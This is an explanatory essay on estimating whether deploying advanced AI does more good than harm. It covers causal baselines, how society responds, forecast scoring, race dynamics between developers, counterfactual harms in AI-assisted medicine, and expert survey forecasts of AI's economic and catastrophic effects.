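# Forecasting how society responds to advanced AI, and whether deploying it does more good than harm

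## What the net effect of AI means and why human responses decide it

The net effect of an AI system is the expected value of the world if people use the system, minus the expected value if they do not. Estimating it requires forecasting both the technology and how people will respond, including how quickly they adopt the system, where research money goes, which rules governments write and which precautions companies take. Most published AI forecasting is about the technology, especially when machines will match human ability. Forecasts of human responses are scarcer, even though those responses can determine whether the net effect is positive or negative.

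Two names for advanced AI recur in this literature. The first is *transformative AI*. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is about consequences, a machine need not resemble a person to qualify. A system that does little more than read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments would count if it sped up science enough.

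*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, describes what a system can do, but sources define the required ability differently. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, requires only work at or above human level, and AGI has that meaning from here on. RAND Europe (2025) counts only cognitive work, so a system that cannot do physical tasks could qualify. Forecasts vary widely with such differences in wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

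*Deployment* means putting a system into use at scale, as distinct from building it. The *collective response* is what populations, research funders, companies and governments do about the system, including what they do in advance. A *counterfactual* is what would happen under a different choice, and the *baseline* is the counterfactual that someone compares with the world after deployment. Choosing a baseline is hard because a rival may deploy something similar anyway.

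### The formula

In symbols:

Net effect = E[value | do(deploy)] − E[value | do(not deploy)]

E stands for expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The vertical bar means "given". The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) describes P(Y | X = x) as the probability of Y after someone observes that X equals x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) as the probability of Y after an outside intervention forces X to equal x.

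The blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D as an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, so the difference doesn't show that taking vitamin D nearly halves anyone's risk. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might lower the risk a little.

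Deployment raises the same difficulty, because companies do not deploy at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society is equally likely to be well or badly prepared for some system. Without the system, a prepared society has a value of 10 and an unprepared one a value of 0. Deployment lowers the value by 1 in either case. The developer can tell fairly well whether society is prepared, and deploys nine times in ten when it is and one time in ten when it is not. Although deployment always does harm, the worlds with it have an average value of 8 and those without it an average of 1, so someone comparing them might conclude that deployment adds 7. Under *do*, the developer's judgement no longer determines which worlds get the system, so forced deployment averages 4 and forced abstention averages 5.

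According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the difference between what we observe and what happens when we intervene can be arbitrarily large, even when the intervention is tiny. Predicting the effects of an intervention from observations therefore requires assumptions about what causes what. Anyone who estimates the net effect of AI relies on such assumptions, stated or not.

Someone has to choose what *Value* in the formula measures. It could be lives saved, income, people's satisfaction with their lives or humanity's chance of long-run survival, and these measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. For example, a system might raise everybody's income by a fifth but carry a 1% chance of ending civilisation. Deploying it would raise expected income to about 1.19 times the present level (0.99 × 1.2) but lower the chance of survival by one percentage point. No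 forecast can determine which measure to use. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still decide differently, because they weigh security risks against innovation differently. The same choice of value arises in models of when to deploy, where waiting may mean more deaths now but greater safety later.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

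Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to society into three stages:

- *Capability existence* is the first moment at which a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment* comes when people have worked that ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

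Most of the benefits and harms that make up the net effect occur at the third stage, but most forecasts are about the first. The gaps between stages can be long. After American factories began to adopt electric power, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help with its own roll-out, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past lags will hold. Still, user counts measure the second stage, and reorganising a firm around a chatbot takes longer than signing up for one.

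A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because a forecast of capability gives, at best, an earliest date for its effects on society. How long those effects take to arrive and whether people will welcome them are separate questions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) also treat whether AI will transform society as an open question, which comes logically before whether the transformation helps or harms. In their view, experts disagree about this largely because they hold different views of history and technological change, and knowing more about the technology would not resolve the disagreement.

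Some forecasters address the third stage directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a question about how large AI's impact will be in 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and the rise of humans at level 10. A forecast of AI's impact is closer to an estimate of its net effect than a date for AGI is, but the scale measures only size, so a golden age and a catastrophe could receive the same level.

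### How a reaction changes the sign

People can step in at several points between an AI capability and the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this path into five links, which are development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its running example, a criminal has an AI system write tailored phishing emails, breaks into an arms manufacturer's files and sells the contents to a foreign state. The manufacturer can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to spot such emails, restrict access to the sensitive files, and plant false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means lowering the expected harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

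Testing a model before release can therefore reveal only part of the risk. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose also assessing the society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock straight away, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. When they tried this on Australia, they could not say whether its resilience was adequate, because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries.

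A small sum shows how much can turn on the reaction. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10. If nobody reacts, it does harm of 12. If institutions react in time, it does harm of only 4. Set the value of the baseline at 0. The net effect is then −2 without a timely reaction and +6 with one, and if *p* is the probability of a timely reaction,

expected net effect = 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 2.

This is positive only if *p* exceeds 25%. Two forecasters could agree on everything technical about the system and on every benefit and harm in the sum, and disagree about deployment only because they expect institutions to behave differently. If one puts the chance of a timely reaction at 20% and the other at 30%, the first gets −0.4 and should oppose deployment, while the second gets +0.4 and should favour it.

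In practice, reactions can also reduce the benefits. If the rules that cut the harm to 4 also remove 3 units of benefit, a timely reaction yields +3 instead of +6, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. The probability *p* also needs a *do* operator, because it is the chance that institutions react in time if somebody goes ahead and deploys. That chance may be well below how often institutions reacted in time when developers waited for them to be ready.

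In a current example from December 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing their models. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own switch to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Arab News, in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, reported that eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for organisations everywhere to make the same switch, and that American and British officials had set a goal of early 2031 for it. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Anthropic's latest findings came from unreleased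 models, so the collective response began while the capability was still at the first of the three stages.

How much damage follows will depend on how many organisations replace their encryption in time, which no test of the models can reveal. There have been many warnings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies told organisations they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), concedes in *Our principles* that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". There is much less evidence about what institutions do after such warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, so anyone estimating *p* has few past cases to use.

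### What a probability forecast is and how to grade it

"There is a 30% chance that institutions will react in time" is a probability forecast, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. A single outcome cannot show that 30% was wrong, so grading requires many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled predictor.

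The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score only by reporting what they believe. For someone who believes the chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 50% to look cautious gives 0.25, and reporting 0% to look decisive gives 0.30.

A good average score can hide the errors that matter most for a decision, because predicting rare events well may improve the average only a little, and in this field the rare events include the worst ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who reports those rates scores about 0.149, where lower is better. Knowing the outcome of every 5% question in advance would improve the score only to 0.125.

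*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also warns that a forecaster can score well while being overconfident, whereas a decision that weighs a probability against harms needs the probability itself to be right. In the calculation about timely reactions, a forecast of 30% when the true chance is 20% is enough to make a harmful deployment look beneficial. That error worsens the expected score only by its square, from 0.16 to 0.17, which hardly anyone would notice in a table of averages.

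The net effect of deploying an AI system is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. If society deploys the system, we can eventually check how accurately forecasters predicted the world with it. We can never check their forecasts of the world without it, because that world won't come about, so that part of the comparison has to rest on an argument about what would have happened.

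## Choosing the world to compare with

Anyone arguing about the world without the system first has to specify which world they mean. In an invented example, outcomes are valued on a scale from 0, a catastrophe, to 1, the best future anyone can realistically hope for. Deploying the system now has a value of 0.90. The table compares this with five baselines, whose values are also invented.

| Baseline | Value of that world | Net effect of deploying now | Whose decision it suits |
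|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI, ever | 0.60 | +0.30 | Humanity as a whole |
| AI kept at today's level | 0.70 | +0.20 | Humanity, or the main governments acting together |
| AI restricted to tools | 0.85 | +0.05 | Governments |
| The same system, deployed later | 0.95 | −0.05 | A government that licenses AI, or a company choosing a release date |
| A rival's system instead | 0.80 | +0.10 | One company, or one country in a race |

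The system is the same in every row, but deploying it looks like a large gain in one row and a loss in another. The right row depends on who is deciding, because the baseline should be the world that would follow if that decision-maker decided against deployment.

Only humanity as a whole could choose a world without advanced AI, since one company could not bring it about by abstaining. Comparing with that world therefore suits the question of whether anyone should build such systems at all. The comparison tends to favour deployment, because everyone alive today would otherwise die of ordinary causes. It is also the hardest baseline to value, because it requires a view of how humanity would fare for centuries without the technology.

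Society would keep changing even if AI stayed at today's level. The American think tank AEI quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, as saying in 2025 that if development stopped at that year's level, fields such as medicine and law would still see a decade of major changes as people worked out how to use what they had. Crediting a new system with all the growth of the following decade overstates its net effect, because older systems would have produced some of that growth anyway. The baseline also changes as AI improves, so an estimate made against the AI of 2025 needs redoing for a decision in late 2026.

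### Tool World and Agent World

For the baseline in which AI remains a tool, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, offers a worked comparison of two extreme economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces a worker or a researcher. In Agent World, AI agents can do both jobs unaided, and firms can make more of them by buying more computing hardware. Output in Agent World is

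Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many human workers one agent is worth. In Tool World the term ωN is zero.

Researchers raise A, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, all researchers are humans assisted by AI, and their number grows slowly. Agent World can add researchers as fast as it can add computers. The extra researchers and workers raise output, and some of that output pays for more computers.

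Nobody knows the values of most of the AI parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. An agent could do the work of one to ten people in production and one to 20 in research, and society could spend 0.3% to 10% of GDP on computing hardware. Growth averaged 1.8% a year with no AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's.

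A few runaway simulations pull these averages up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, and an economy that grows at 4.6% for 20 years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. In about 2% of the runs, Agent World did worse than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade vary even more widely, from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026).

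Sytsma also assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Agent World has no accidents, loss of control or political backlash. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of the benefits if all goes well, and those benefits are only part of the net effect.

Sytsma estimates that Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost by 2045. The lower figure is for the most cautious planner considered, who gives little weight to the few spectacular runs. Sytsma points out that a little over a year's output is a small amount to give up to avoid a serious chance of human extinction. The amount would probably rise if the calculation ran beyond 2045.

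The model contains only one economy. A government that restricts AI to tools at home gets Tool World only if other countries do the same. Otherwise it gets slower growth at home and whatever risks come from agents built abroad.

### Waiting, and being replaced by a rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. Later in June OpenAI updated a rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

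A general release in April would thus have given the public this class of model a few months early. Comparing that release with a world in which nobody ever gets such a model would have exaggerated both its benefits and its harms. Still, a few months can matter a lot if defenders use them to repair software before attackers have the same tools.

When the alternative is deploying the same system later, the comparison depends mostly on what happens during the delay. Sytsma estimates that bringing forward by one year the point at which agents can replicate themselves is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a range from 20% to 380%. But the model assumes that alignment is no longer a problem, so it leaves out any gain in safety from waiting, which in practice is the main reason to wait.

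A company that holds back doesn't know whether it will get to deploy later or watch a rival deploy first. Let *r* be the probability that a rival deploys if the company holds back. With the values from the table,

value of holding back = 0.80*r* + 0.95(1 − *r*) = 0.95 − 0.15*r*.

Deploying is worth 0.90, so it wins only if *r* exceeds one third. If *r* is 20%, holding back is worth 0.92 and the company should wait. If *r* is 60%, holding back is worth 0.86 and the company should deploy. In general,

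threshold for *r* = (value if nobody deploys now − value of deploying) / (value if nobody deploys now − value if the rival deploys).

The calculation assumes that deploying keeps the rival out. If the rival would deploy anyway, the company only adds a second system, and a world with both may be worth far less than 0.90. In the Mythos example, no one knows whether OpenAI's model would have come out sooner, later or at the same time if Anthropic had released its own in April.

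### When every developer expects the others to deploy

"If we don't, someone else will" amounts to a claim that *r* is close to 1. The argument is older than AI. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes on a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, gives the example of a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because another applicant would otherwise take it. That scientist may well be right, since the laboratory will fill the post and the other applicants' decisions don't depend on this scientist's.

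AI developers do watch each other. Suppose two developers both use the numbers above, and each thinks the other is 80% likely to deploy. Both deploy, and each sees its forecast confirmed. With the same technology, if each had put the chance at 20%, both would have held back, and their forecasts would have looked just as good. By their own figures, they would also have ended up with 0.95 instead of 0.90.

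With more developers, even mild suspicion of each competitor is enough to make them all deploy. Suppose there are five, and each believes that any one of the other four has a 10% chance of deploying, independently of the rest. Each then puts the chance that at least one of the four deploys at 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. That is just over the threshold, so all five deploy.

The developers also can't all be right that their own system is worth 0.90 and everyone else's 0.80. If the systems are equally good, at 0.85 each, the threshold rises to 0.10/0.10, or 100%. Holding back is then at least as good as deploying, whatever the rival does. The case for going first depends on the developer's system being better than the rival's, which the developer is poorly placed to judge.

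Comparing each developer with whoever would replace it can leave nobody responsible for a bad result. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes two factories on a river, where the fish die if either factory dumps its pollutant. If both dump, neither could have saved the fish by stopping alone, so neither is responsible under a definition that requires the power to have prevented the outcome. The paper calls this a responsibility gap. Some AI companies' safety policies contain similar reasoning, in clauses that allow weaker safeguards once a rival has released something similarly risky.

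Harm can also build up in small amounts, for instance if each new model makes cyberattacks slightly cheaper. In Glover's example, as Pomona College summarises it, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a share of the harm equal to one lunch.

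A regulator can avoid the problem by comparing a world where all the developers deploy with one where none of them do. It can also lower *r* through domestic licences or international agreements, so it should not treat *r* as fixed. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that treating AGI as inevitable, on the grounds that another company will build it if this one does not, gives governments an excuse for inaction.

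Leonard Dung and a co-author argue similarly about countries in *Against racing to AGI*, saying that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the racers would gain and neglect the alternatives. If this is right, 0.90 is too high and *r* is easier to change than racers suppose. How much easier depends on the incentives of everyone involved, which researchers study using strategic models of AI races.

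### Harms that would not have happened without the AI

A hospital or a taxi company usually compares an AI system with the person who would otherwise do the job. Lehner and Yeo (2025) argue in *When is using AI the rational choice?* that this comparison can lead a rational manager to reject a system that plainly helps the people it serves. Their first example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. In September 2023 a study found that Cruise's cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and GM took the cars off the road everywhere. About a year later GM gave up on robotaxis.

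Lehner and Yeo call such an event a *counterfactual miss*, meaning a bad decision that a person working without the AI would not have made. A *counterfactual hit* is a good decision that the person would not have made alone. Their main example is a clinic where radiologists use AI to look for cancer. All the numbers are illustrative. For every 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer, the AI changes 195 diagnoses:

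| Effect of using the AI | Patients | Extra value to the clinic if someone notices | Chance that someone notices | Contribution per patient screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the radiologist would have missed | 25 | +5 | 1% | +0.001 |
| Causes the radiologist to miss a cancer | 10 | −30 | 80% | −0.240 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 90 | +5 | 1% | +0.005 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% | −0.014 |

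If all that matters is whether the diagnoses are right, using the AI has an expected value of 0.400 per patient, compared with 0.18 for radiologists working alone. The contributions in the table add up to −0.248, which lowers the clinic's expected value from using the AI to about 0.15. The clinic therefore declines to use the AI because it would do slightly worse, even though patients would do much better.

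Almost all of the loss comes from ten patients. A missed cancer often leads to a review, which may conclude that the radiologist would have seen the tumour without the AI, and a malpractice suit may follow. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to find out whether the AI deserves the credit. The result is also sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a penalty of −26 instead of −30, the clinic's figure would be 0.184 and it would use the AI. If people noticed the cancers found thanks to the AI as often as the ones missed because of it, the figure would rise to 0.25.

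There is a serious argument for giving harms this extra weight. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) compares two treatments with the same average effect on survival. The first harms nobody. Under the second, one patient in ten dies who would have recovered without treatment, but the treatment makes up for this by saving more of the others. Most people would prefer the first, and a simple average can't explain why. AI adds a practical reason for caution, since a software fault in one self-driving car may be present in the whole fleet, whereas a bad human driver drives only one car.

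But counting harms against a baseline can produce absurd rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, with these results:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest stay as they are.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

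At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to nothing. If the six possible outcomes are scored from 1 for death to 6 for a complete cure, all three options have an expected value of 3.5, so a doctor comparing expected values would have no reason to switch.

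The circle arises because Sawant and Stensrud count how many patients a treatment harms, not how badly, and because the baseline changes with each comparison. Measuring every option against one fixed baseline would remove the circle, though someone would still have to choose that baseline.

So extra weight for harms is defensible when it reflects something about the harm itself, such as a person who would otherwise have been safe or a fault that may recur. In the clinic, much of that weight reflects only what people happen to notice. A cancer missed because the clinic rejected the AI is just as bad for the patient, but no review will record it as a result of that decision. For judging whether the AI does good, the right comparison is 0.400 against 0.18. The 0.15 is better read as a forecast of what clinics will do. That forecast still belongs in an estimate of the net effect, because a system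 that its owners withdraw after one accident no longer prevents others.

Changing how people use a system can remove much of the asymmetry. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, radiologists accept the AI's confident findings of cancer and judge every other scan themselves. The AI then can't lead them to drop a correct diagnosis of cancer, and both patients and clinics benefit. Lehner and Yeo also consider replacing COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending. If a new algorithm replaces it outright, journalists will find the people who were released under the new algorithm, would have stayed in prison under COMPAS, and later committed serious crimes. If courts run the two side by side, people can also see the crimes that the new algorithm would have prevented.

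## Asking forecasters about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress

The values in the table of baselines were invented. To get real estimates, researchers describe several possible futures and ask people what would happen in each. The answers are *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of what will happen if some other event occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects temperatures under different air pollution scenarios. For AI, the condition is usually how fast the technology improves.

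### From scenarios to numbers

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others about the American economy. Their method has five steps, shown here with the economists' answers about GDP growth in the five years to 2030.

1. *Write the scenarios.* In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days.
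2. *Ask how likely each scenario is.* On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.
3. *Ask for outcomes within each scenario.* The median forecasts of annual growth were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%.
4. *Check that the answers fit together.* Someone's overall expectation should equal the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by probability. Here that is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, and the economists' separate overall forecast was also 2.5%. (Medians need not match this closely.) Karger and colleagues contacted people whose answers clashed and let them revise.
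5. *Combine the forecasters and compare the scenarios.* The gap between rapid and slow progress is 1.3 percentage points of growth a year.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. Forecasters had to judge for themselves how much regulation, social norms or practical difficulties would delay its use. Each answer therefore includes a guess about how society would respond, but the survey doesn't separate that guess from the rest of the forecast.

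How researchers combine the answers matters most for rare disasters. Karger and colleagues mainly report medians, which keep one extreme answer from moving the result. But if three forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11%. The mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss if you trust all three equally.

### Who answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, will run for three years and surveys its members monthly. The institute calls each survey a wave. According to its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to map what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of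 the public.

Karger and colleagues ran their survey once, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how interested people already were in AI.

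### What the 23% measured

LEAP's first report gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the state of AI. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose, to adapt the numbers in that post, that a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This forecaster would honestly answer 36% to the survey's question, but 23% to the question in the report. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so nobody can now tell which question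 the 23% figure is for.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. Ezra Karger, who works on both surveys, defended the design, arguing that researchers will be able to score forecasts against a panel's verdict in 2030. He also pointed out that the report's main findings don't depend on this question. Both points are fair, but the institute could also have asked directly about the chance of rapid progress, as titotal suggests.

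The economists' 14% needs a similar caution. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge "rapid" to be the best match, which can differ from the probability of rapid progress itself. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and thinks the panel will err one time in ten in either direction, would answer 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, which is 14%. The figure is also getting old, as LEAP panellists surveyed in February 2026 already gave rapid progress a higher probability. The forecasts of outcomes within each scenario are safer to use, since they take the scenario as given.

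### The two sides of the ledger

LEAP devoted two consecutive waves to the harms and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, which ran in May and June 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which ran in June and July. The table gives the median expert's forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends.

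| Outcome | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

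Experts expect some of these changes whether AI progress is slow or rapid. They expect reported cybercrime losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double even if progress is slow. They also expect deaths from the three diseases, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, to fall by a third without rapid progress. Many doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

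The median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian. Experts also expect rapid progress to bring growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and close to 6% in poorer economies, a rate those economies nearly reached in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that automation would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms and informal jobs into more productive work.

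Forecasters expect rapid progress to come with an extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk by 2100, and with 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050. These figures can be roughly compared by counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, such a catastrophe kills at least 800 million, so the extra risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving that many people from the three diseases would take about 56 years at the 2050 rate. On these two items alone, and with the smallest catastrophe that counts, the harms and benefits are closer than the headline forecasts suggest. Including ten extra years of life for everyone would shift the balance strongly towards rapid progress, but including a catastrophe that killed everybody, and so prevented all later generations, would shift it even more strongly towards slow progress.

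The choice of measure matters just as much for the benefits to users, which look large in dollars but very small in life satisfaction. Experts predict that in 2026 the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month, and that this will reach $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Yet they expect life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progresses. Forecasters noted that even the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average.

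In Wave 8 of LEAP, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. These answers are compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The question covers a shorter period, and respondents probably answered with the outcome they thought most likely, whereas an expected value would also count unlikely disasters.

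### Growth, jobs and the source of disagreement

The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues are more cautious than LEAP's experts. Even with rapid progress, they expect American growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. The extra growth would accumulate to make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast. Superforecasters expect growth of 4.0% with rapid progress, and the AI industry and policy specialists expect 5.3%.

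They expect larger changes in how many people work. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. For 2050, economists forecast 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Among some 270 million adults, the difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. If progress is rapid, economists expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. They still expect the median household to have a higher income than with slow progress, $100,000 a year instead of about $92,000.

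These forecasts could be too conservative. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored respondents to past growth rates, and it may have left out people with the most extreme views of what AI will be able to do.

Why do economists disagree with each other? The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. For growth to 2030 the shares are:

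- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario
- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen

If Cunningham were right, disagreement about which scenario will happen should account for a large share of the variance compared with disagreement about outcomes within the same scenario. Its share is tiny, and the same holds for jobs and wealth. For labour force participation in 2050, the first kind of disagreement makes up 0.2% of the variance and the second makes up 39.7%.

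There are two reasons for caution about this finding. First, "rapid" covers a wide range of progress, so two economists who give different growth rates for it may be imagining different AI systems. The written explanations suggest that this happened only to a limited extent, since people who departed from the scenario as described mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. Second, these economists think growth would differ by only about one percentage point between the scenarios, so disagreement about which one will happen can't make their growth forecasts differ much. That disagreement would matter much more among people who expect rapid progress to bring 20% growth.

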